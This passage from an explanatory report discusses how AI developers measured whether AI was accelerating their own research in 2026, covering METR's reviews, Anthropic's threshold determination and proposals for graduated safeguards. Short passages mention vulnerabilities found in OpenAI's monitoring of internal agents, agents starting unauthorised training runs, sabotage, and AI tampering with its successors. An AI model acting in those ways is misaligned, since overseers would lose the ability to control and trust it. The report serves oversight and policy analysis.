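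The ratio depends heavily on the length of the comparison. The last row of this table extends the same calculation to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the end of the baseline period:

| Mythos Preview compared with | Days between releases | Points gained | Ratio to normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 61 | 9 | 3.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 134 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 407 | 23 | 1.3 |

On the old trend, Opus 4.5 should have scored about 150 instead of 145, so part of the later gain may have been a return to that trend. Todd suggests this explanation in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, along with a second one, an unusually large increase in training compute. Comparing scores over a longer period reduces the influence of such one-off effects, but it also averages a recent acceleration with months of ordinary progress.

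#### Whether the last step brings back the per-model problem

The third step compares each model with a recent one, but it avoids the mistake of judging one model at a time because the assessor then compares the pace with a fixed trend. Gradual acceleration therefore shows up eventually. If the nine-release series continued at 8% per release, the pace would pass five times the baseline at the 21st release.

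The test does not count accumulated progress, so a company that advanced at four times the normal pace for three years would make twelve years of normal progress without ever crossing the threshold.

The paper justifies the number five by adding up extra progress. A company that doubles its pace for a year makes 12 extra months of progress. At five times the pace, it makes the same gain in three months, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. The paper therefore treats Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up as comparable, even though its test would register only the second.

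A test of the extra progress itself would register both. The assessor would add up the months of progress beyond the baseline, much as in a CUSUM without an allowance, and act when the total reached 12. If the nine-release series continued at the same rate, the total would reach 12 at the 11th release, 20 months before the fivefold test was met.

Short comparisons are also noisy. A company normally gains about 4 points in three months, and the error in the difference between two scores is about 3.5 points. If a company were improving at twice its normal pace, the measured pace could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.7 times normal. Five times the normal pace would still stand out, but a threshold of twice the normal pace would need a longer comparison.

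A company could also lower its ratio by releasing a model later. If Anthropic had released the same Mythos Preview 134 days later, the ratio would have been 1.3 instead of 2.7. According to the paper, it would be preferable to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, and outside audits may be necessary.

### Lagging and leading evidence

A capability index is lagging evidence because it measures the results of past research. The gain up to Mythos Preview came from work staff did with earlier models. Anthropic made this point when it judged the model in April: "The measurement looks backward; the threshold looks forward." Any research speedup from Mythos Preview itself could only show in the scores of its successors.

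Public discoveries lag as well. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted all the public data they could find on discoveries that AI might contribute to. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but they saw no dramatic acceleration in optimizations, such as faster algorithms. Optimizations are the closest of the three to AI research, but companies may keep their best ones secret, so the public record is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

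Leading evidence can show that acceleration is coming before it affects finished models. Chan and colleagues classify tests of AI on research tasks as leading indicators, but these tests mostly cover software engineering and reveal little about whether AI can come up with good ideas or choose between them. Staff surveys can also give early warning. Todd notes that Anthropic's researchers reported a median twofold productivity gain with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly before the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview. If the rise was real, later models should have arrived faster.

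Todd also watches the price of computing power. It used to fall by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 it rose by 30% in four months. If AI workers become more valuable, companies will pay more for the chips they run on. But ordinary demand for coding tools would also raise the price, so an increase is only a reason to look further.

Lagging evidence is more certain than leading evidence but takes longer to arrive. Suppose AI doubles a company's pace of progress in January, and the first model to benefit is ready for testing in May. The company then needs about five more months of scores, until October, to see the difference. By then, on Anthropic's illustrative figures, effective compute would have grown 27-fold since January, compared with about fivefold at the normal pace. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to measure very recent acceleration.

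### False alarms and late detection

A more sensitive test detects acceleration earlier but gives more false alarms. SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*, a guide to statistical software, shows the effect of lowering the limit h from 5 to 4. The average wait to detect a shift of half a standard deviation falls from 38 measurements to about 27, but false alarms come about every 170 measurements instead of every 465.

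The trend-break test of Ho and colleagues gives far more false alarms than either chart. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's pace has really doubled, and the test would detect a real doubling 90% of the time. An alarm then means a doubling with a probability of:

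0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.38) ≈ 21%

The probability would be 42% at the lowest false-alarm rate and 16% at the highest. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend their method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation. They think better statistical methods could reduce the false alarms.

Anthropic used a check that other developers could copy. For each past release date, it recalculated the whole index using only the data available then, to see whether each new model looked like a break in the trend when it was released. If most did, another apparent break is weak evidence of a real change in the trend.

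How many false alarms a company should accept depends on what it does after an alarm. A 21% chance of a doubled pace easily justifies a few weeks of extra analysis, but it would be a weak reason to halt development. The company could use a sensitive test to trigger a full assessment and require stronger evidence for the most demanding safeguards. Todd would check whether the next one or two big releases are also above the trend. With a release every two months, confirmation could take up to four more months, so a company that wants it needs less demanding safeguards in the meantime.

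## How developers judged the crossing in 2026

For most of 2026, Anthropic was judging whether it had crossed its research-automation threshold while evidence was still coming in. In February it rated the risk from automated research as very low. In August it estimated the speed-up at just below 2x, and in November it determined that it had met the threshold. Google and OpenAI also published evidence about their own research, which is harder to compare with a number.

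### February: far from full automation

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. It judged that the model could do long software-engineering tasks to a high standard but was "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. It therefore rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as "very low". The report has five pages on this risk and 45 on the risk of sabotage by AI.

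In a review published in May, METR found the rating poorly supported. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from full automation, but METR objected that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it, and that this could also be dangerous. In the Amdahl's law example, research was already five times as fast while people still did 16% of the work.

METR also found the evidence weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of it was not public, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because it had few respondents, offered only coarse answers and asked people to judge something they tend to judge badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

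METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the release. By then, METR's own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields by itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. Such evidence can't justify a release, because it comes afterwards. If progress speeds up, it may not come until the next model is already in use.

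### Summer: models on the trend

METR also checked individual models before their release. On June 9, METR (2026) published its results for Claude Mythos 5, which it had tested on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It also made mistakes that a good researcher would avoid, such as focusing on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended project. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

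The tasks were too easy to show the limit of what Mythos 5 could do, but METR thought the results fitted a "roughly on-trend" advance. Comparing a model with the trend helps in judging whether that model is a surprise, but is less useful for judging the total gain, because a model can be exactly on a trend that has already become steeper.

METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from information supplied by Anthropic. The company provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of its team that tracks AI research. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text. As public tests become too easy, outside evaluators depend more on what developers know about their own models.

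### August: just below two

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, so they could no longer show that a model was safely below the threshold. The rating for automated research rose to "low" from the "very low" in February's summary, although the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes it as staying at "low", with noticeably less conviction.

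In the public version of its Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that the acceleration in 2025 had other causes, but thought its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued up to July 15, the date the report describes.

METR saw a more detailed private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures.

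At 1.97 times the old pace, two years of progress take a year and six days. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, effective compute would grow 76-fold in a year instead of the 81-fold that counts as doubling the pace. No existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two", which would also be true of a 1.2-fold speedup. Anthropic told the public whether it had crossed its threshold, but not how close it was.

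In its November review of this part of the Risk Report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed what METR calls the company's "early warning threshold" by July 15. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. They disagreed more about the public description than about the underlying estimate.

Soon after publication, Zvi Mowshowitz argued more broadly that Anthropic had several times conceded a version of his objections and then left its conclusions unchanged. He also pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the Risk Report but had not.

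### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR based its November review on a much larger investigation, which it published on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

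This gave METR evidence that no system card contains. For example, it knew when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. Most of the team agreed, but not all of it. The estimates varied widely:

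| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Main analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The 95% interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks alone are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration. METR's judgment also relied on other internal evidence.

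METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's own index may have scored its earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later gain. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing them with other developers' models would understate Anthropic's progress. METR also thought the doubling could partly reflect an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025. But if automation was closer than the evidence showed, the true acceleration could have been higher.

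#### AI's share of the acceleration

More computing power is an obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power rented at short notice. But METR had seen the records of training compute and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

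Its best guess was that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other. One person METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The 80% matters because Anthropic defines a doubling relative to the pace it would have expected without the extra help from AI. Suppose the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and the contributions add up. AI then contributes 0.8 of the increase and everything else 0.2. Without the extra help from AI, the pace would be 1.2, so the actual pace is only about 1.7 times the expected one. A doubling would require a pace of 2.4.

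On these figures, Anthropic's pace is double its past pace, but less than double what it would have been without AI. However, AI already gave some help during the earlier period, so the pace without AI was probably below 1.2. If it was 1, the company would be exactly at its threshold. METR's estimates are far too rough to settle this.

The acceleration still came mostly from people using AI. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though staff described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

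#### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR could disclose that a redaction mattered but not what had been redacted. It says the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". The commercial reason is plausible because faster research methods are valuable to competitors, which also means that secrecy will probably increase as the speed-up grows.

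METR also disclosed that midway through its work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

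METR's estimate is still the strongest public evidence on any developer's pace. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most information about AI and its risks has come from the companies themselves. But METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it published an unwelcome conclusion about the August Risk Report. Readers can't reproduce the estimate, but they can give it some weight because the people who made it saw the data and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

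### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic disclosed its final judgment in the documents for its stock-market listing, not in a Risk Report. To sell shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a description of its business and its risks, which it can amend several times.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
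| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

In the November 2 version, Anthropic based its warning on internal estimates and on what it expected from future models. That version also included the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." The company removed that sentence eight days later. According to Zinner, Anthropic based the new determination on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on the performance of its existing models.

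The listing gave Anthropic reasons to be careful about this disclosure. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion. Investors can sue a company for failing to disclose a risk, so a company unsure whether it has crossed a threshold may prefer to announce the crossing early.

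Acceleration can also attract investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Both incentives favour announcing the crossing, whereas the burden of extra safeguards favours delay, so the determination is not simply an admission against the company's interest. But METR had independently arrived at a similar pace five days earlier, so the share sale is not needed to explain the determination.

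### Why the card and the filing can both be right

The system card assesses one model, Mythos 5.2, while the November 10 determination covers the whole company and its future. Anthropic's policy also counts an expected doubling, so the determination does not require any current model to be above the threshold.

In the nine-release series, research after the eighth release is 1.85 times as fast as at the start. The company could correctly report in the eighth model's system card that the pace has not doubled. If it expects the next release to add another 8%, it could also correctly report the next day that it expects a doubling within two months.

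A forecast also lets the company prepare without waiting the five months or so that benchmark scores might take to confirm a doubling.

But a forecast needs to include a date, because a company that foresaw the entire series after the first release could already say, 16 months in advance, that it expected a doubling. Anthropic did not say in its filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected it. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic was responding to something weeks away or more than a year away.

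Anthropic could make such a determination easier to check without revealing its methods by giving METR a dated forecast of its capability index and letting METR publish afterwards how accurate it was. A single forecast that proved too high would not show that the company had been wrong to act, because the purpose of using forecasts is to prepare early. If several forecasts were all too high or all too low, Anthropic would need to change how it makes them.

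#### What Anthropic did next

Development continued after the determination, and Anthropic's policy did not require it to stop. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages by November 12. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that it would publish more. It had also promised in the Mythos 5.2 system card to publish more about overall trends in acceleration.

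The policy sets out plans for this stage, including logging critical development work. Anthropic explains in its filing that it plans this logging because parts of the research may become hard for any person or group to understand and control as Claude does more of the work. Anthropic also aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outside participants in its established bug-bounty programmes, which pay people to report such weaknesses.

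Basing the determination on a forecast gives the company time to put these measures in place, but only if it starts immediately. The public documents from November show that Anthropic accepted that the conditions for the plans had been met, but not how many of the measures were already working.

### Staff estimates of their own speed

Throughout the year, Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than the company's models showed. In informal emoji polls on Slack, by October they estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

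Some of the gap is to be expected, because faster staff still have to wait for chips. Ajeya Cotra's assumptions give a rough conversion. If half of normal progress comes from more computing power, which stays on its old path, and the other half comes from better methods, which improve with the square root of researchers' speed L, then:

acceleration factor = (1 + √L) ÷ 2

| Time in 2026 | Reported speed-up of staff | Implied acceleration factor |
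|---|---|---|
| February, with Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median) | 1.2 |
| March, with Mythos Preview | 4 times (median) | 1.5 |
| October, with the best internal model | 12 times (average) | 2.2 |

The polls suggest an acceleration similar to that in METR's benchmark analysis. This is weaker support than it appears, because it is uncertain how much speeding up staff raises the pace of progress. Redwood Research's estimate of the staff speed-up needed to double the pace is lower than Cotra's, and Anthropic's is much higher. The three surveys also asked different people in different ways.

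People may answer such questions by thinking of the tasks they do now. Suppose a researcher used to run two experiments a week and now runs ten with AI. Doing the same ten without AI would take five weeks, so she might report a fivefold speed-up. But without AI she would not have run the other eight, because they were not worth the time. If each is worth a quarter as much as one of her original two, her useful output has only doubled.

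An average can also hide large disagreements. In a forum discussion on *wunan's shortform*, one contributor noted that heavy users in an earlier Anthropic survey reported a median gain of 2 times but a mean above 3. A few very high answers could produce that difference. Another participant did not believe the figures, because METR's research had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

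Redwood Research objected that it was unclear what Anthropic meant by a fourfold gain. On a straightforward interpretation, Anthropic would do just as well if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered that very unlikely. If AI makes someone code eight times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half of their work, they are only about 1.8 times as productive overall.

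Larger surveys solve only some of these problems. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes a METR survey of 349 researchers, engineers and managers from February to April 2026. In a sample that large, one missing answer matters little, but an error that most respondents share remains. To correct such an error, a company would have to measure speed directly, for example by randomly assigning similar tasks to be done with or without AI. Such trials become harder to run as fewer people are willing to work without AI.

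### Arguments over the doubling

Cotra interprets the evidence most strongly, and she states in her essay's title that AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now. Her reading fits METR's main estimate and its view that AI has become the largest cause. But under her assumptions, researchers would have to work about seven times as fast for AI to raise the pace from 1 to 1.8, as in the calculation above. In March, Anthropic's staff claimed only a fourfold gain, and Redwood doubted it was that large.

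Either productivity rose a lot between March and October, or progress is less sensitive to computing power than Cotra assumes, or the pace has not doubled. A large rise in productivity is possible, since staff gained access to several stronger models in those months. More data on how much faster researchers complete whole projects would help distinguish these explanations.

Sceptics can accept METR's figures and still doubt that they describe AI progress in general. METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to specify and grade, which are also the easiest for developers to train for. A company could double its rate of improvement on such tasks while improving no faster at choosing research directions. Lorica considers the central finding significant despite this limit. The finding is relevant to research automation because much of the daily work of AI research is well specified, such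 as writing code and running experiments.

Another doubt is that growth across the industry can accelerate even if no company's growth does. Todd calculated in the spring that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and even if those rates stay constant, the combined rate rises as Anthropic's share of revenue increases. Progress in an index of the industry's best models can also accelerate when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

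Revenue is a poor guide to the pace of research. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's figures, or about 4.6-fold at an annual rate. That is far below the tenfold growth Todd described, even though METR found research moving twice as fast in those months.

On balance, the evidence for a real acceleration at Anthropic is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of speed-up. METR had data on unreleased models and ruled out training compute as the explanation. Anthropic, which in August had described its speed-up as less than twofold, came to a similar view. It is still unclear whether the factor was 1.6 or 2.4, and Anthropic's threshold lies between the two.

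### Google and OpenAI

In October, by contrast, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration in its own research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

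Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) that his remarks appeared on November 29.

The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. AI can make a large contribution while the overall pace stays the same, if new ideas are becoming harder to find. Google's assessment also covered the period up to Argon, whereas Kavukcuoglu spoke after further releases. But if AI was a major reason for faster gains, that is close to what Google's acceleration threshold describes. The threshold has no number, so outsiders can't tell how large a change would have led Google to revise its October finding.

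OpenAI's figures on its use of AI suggest that the company is near or above its High level for self-improvement. For example, its agents do three days of work for every day its researchers work. The figures aren't conclusive, because three days of routine agent work may be worth less than one day of work from the good engineer OpenAI uses to define that level.

They also reveal little about the Critical level, which depends on the pace of progress, so OpenAI would need to publish that pace alongside its agents' hours. Outside scrutiny of self-improvement has also been limited. GPT-5.5, for example, had no external evaluator in this category.

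METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining how the company monitors its internal agents, not how fast its research was moving. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it stood on July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes. Monitoring matters for the threshold too, because a company that relies on agents for most of its research needs to know what they are doing.

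The developers' thresholds differ so much that the same evidence would lead to different conclusions at different companies. The table applies METR's findings about Anthropic to each one, ignoring the separate tests for replacing staff at Anthropic and Google:

| Threshold | Would a company in Anthropic's position meet it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, doubled pace | Borderline on current evidence, yes if it expects further acceleration |
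| OpenAI, High | Probably, if staff estimates are even roughly right |
| OpenAI, Critical | No, since the pace is far below 5 times and AI still needs people for the most important work |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Probably, if a doubling is "substantial" and the company can credit it to one model |
| Amazon | No, since people still direct the research |

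## Safeguards that rise with measured automation

With a single threshold, a company's duties can depend on a difference too small to measure. METR put Anthropic's acceleration last summer at 1.97. Under a strict threshold of 2, Anthropic would not have to add any safeguards at that level, but it would have to adopt every measure planned for a doubling if the estimate were 2.00. A company could instead tighten its safeguards gradually as the acceleration factor rises or as AI takes over more of the work.

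In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger "less demanding versions" of the measures for its research-automation threshold. It already recommends a graduated standard for a related risk, sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on heavily. While sabotage is only plausible, a developer can make a fairly simple case for safety, based mostly on what its models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to need more support, such as code review, monitoring and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive people.

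### Slopes and staircases

On a continuous schedule, a formula sets the safeguard for every value of the acceleration factor. Suppose a company reports on its risks every six months at the normal pace and wants each report to cover the same amount of progress when research speeds up. The formula is:

months between reports = 6 ÷ acceleration factor

At a factor of 2, for example, the company would report every three months, and at a factor of 3 every two months.

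With a staircase, the safeguard stays the same over a range of the factor and then tightens. The company might report every six months until the factor reaches 1.5, every four months until it reaches 2, and every three months after that. A staircase is less exact than a curve but easier to run. Staff can't learn new approval rules each time an estimate moves from 1.52 to 1.55, and an outsider can more easily check whether a company has taken a specific step than whether it has followed a curve.

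Each step is still a threshold set by convention, and small gains can still add up to it gradually. But misjudging one step does less harm than misjudging a single threshold that triggers every measure. A company that moves up at 1.6 when it should have moved at 1.5 is late with only one set of modest measures.

A schedule must also be tied to something measurable, and the pace of progress and the automated share of work are relevant to different risks. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace developers' ability to measure capabilities and to develop and test safeguards. It also notes that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation of AI shapes the next. So it makes sense to tie reporting to the pace of progress, and monitoring and human approval to the automated share. A schedule tied only to pace would never tighten if AI did most of the research but only offset a slowdown.

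### Proposals for a staged response

#### Forethought's warning signs

Davidson's first warning sign is a doubling in the pace of software progress, and he considers a tripling very dangerous. He thinks a company that sees a doubling should pause at least temporarily, even while it is still working out whether AI is the cause. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

A sudden jump could take a company past both levels before it had measured either. Davidson therefore adds a second warning sign, a test of whether AI can do research tasks without help. If the test has ten tasks, for example, the company might argue that a model that can't do five of them won't greatly accelerate progress, although the model might still raise the pace by 50%. If a model passes, the company pauses, gives a few employees access and runs a trial to measure how much faster they work. If the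 company then decides to go ahead, it reviews the decision every month for six months and prepares a harder test that would trigger another pause.

The second sign is only as reliable as the tests. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August 2026, so a company using this method today would need much harder ones.

Davidson also proposes a speed limit, whereas most graduated schemes adjust the safeguards to match the pace of progress. The company would work out how fast it could safely advance with its current processes and commit to going no faster. To raise the limit, it would have to publish a new policy. He would allow an exception if keeping to the limit meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

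He writes that protections against AI tampering with its successors should be "ramped up in line with AI's contributions," starting well before the warning signs, but leaves the details of that earlier stage to others.

#### Two thresholds from a workshop

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out two thresholds that came from a two-day workshop with 20 experts. A company reaches the first when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. As a measurable test, the company has reached this threshold if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its researchers and software engineers.

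If output is proportional to staff, a company loses more by giving up AI than by laying off half its staff once AI more than doubles what people produce. Anthropic's researchers reported a median doubling in February 2026 and a fourfold gain in March, so by their own estimates the company passed this threshold early in the year. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling staff productivity gives an acceleration factor of only about 1.2. Despite its name, the "most research and engineering" threshold could therefore serve as an early step in a series of rising safeguards.

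By that point, Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, and to be able to detect agents misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. They recommend strengthening control and security measures gradually as automation increases.

The second threshold is much higher. A company reaches it when AI agents could develop catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with relatively little computing power and only a handful of people helping. By then, they want developers to be telling their governments promptly about new catastrophic risks and to have security that can stop very well-resourced attackers. They note that AI might never reach this level.

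Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They think most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waited until it reached a threshold to start preparing would be too late.

#### Conditional pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried to make this vague word more precise. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an if-then rule. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks and at what level. If companies passed that level, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power from that research to either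 spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer.

This rule could easily be turned into a series of steps, with a company moving more computing power as the acceleration factor rises. Fist and colleagues don't specify amounts. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to draft guidelines in advance on thresholds, human oversight and the division of resources. Passing a threshold would lead the government to consider the shift but wouldn't oblige it to act. Fist and colleagues don't argue that current automation justifies pacing.

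A conditional rule has a political advantage because people who disagree about the future can all accept it. Someone who expects research to speed up fivefold gets a safeguard, while someone who expects a plateau agrees to a requirement that they think will never take effect.

#### Anthropic's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive has argued for slower progress on broader grounds. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance slowly enough for prevention to keep up. On November 30, almost three weeks after Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

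As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. The delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

A fixed waiting period slows research proportionally more as research speeds up, without anyone having to measure the pace. If each model has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four. If a new generation takes two months to build, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about a quarter longer. If automation cut the building time to two weeks, the same wait would double the cycle.

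Critics think 14 days is far too short. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, and calls that assumption optimistic. Six waits would add only 84 days to solve a problem the company had not already solved. The wait also starts only when a new model finishes training, so better scaffolds, extra agents and more delegation to existing models would not trigger it.

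Anthropic took two other measures that a company could scale up or down. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety work, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It may soon set out a more general approach. As of October, it planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

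### What can rise by degrees

Reporting is the easiest safeguard to scale, because a company can do it more often. Outside review can scale too, but its timing needs to change. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. At an acceleration factor of 3, the company makes three months of normal progress in that time. Reviewers who work inside the company can avoid much of this delay. Anthropic has begun working with these embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's.

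A company can raise the share of computing power it gives to safety research by any amount. Davidson tentatively suggests that, once the warning signs appear, a company should use more than twice as much internal inference compute on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) as on improving capabilities. But he acknowledges the two kinds of work can be hard to separate. A company could meet its target by relabelling projects, and a better method for training models to follow instructions might reasonably count as either.

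Review queues grow with automation, so it is better to reserve human approval for research decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as giving agents new permissions or changing how the company monitors them. A company could instead require approval for the largest training runs first and later for smaller ones.

Security against states is different. A company that closes nine out of ten ways to steal its weights may keep out ordinary criminals, but a capable intelligence service will look for the tenth. Clymer and colleagues expect that defending against the most capable attackers will take years of concerted effort and go far beyond current practice. A company therefore has to decide when to start this work, and can calculate the answer from how fast it expects the acceleration factor to grow:

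factor at which to start = factor at which the safeguard is needed ÷ growth in the factor during the work

In the series of releases that each speed up research by 8%, the speedup factor grows 2.5-fold in two years. If a company needs the security by the time research is three times as fast, and the work takes two years, it should start when the factor is about 1.2. If it needs the security by the time research is twice as fast, the formula gives 0.8, so it should have started about six months before research began to accelerate. If it starts only when research is already twice as fast, research will be five times as fast by the time it finishes.

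The formula depends on a forecast that could easily be wrong. If acceleration stalls at 1.3, the company will have built the security earlier than research automation required, but the security would still protect models that are dangerous for other reasons, such as their skill at hacking. Fist and colleagues recommend early measures that are either cheap or useful even if research automation turns out to matter little, and security largely meets the second criterion.

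### A sample schedule

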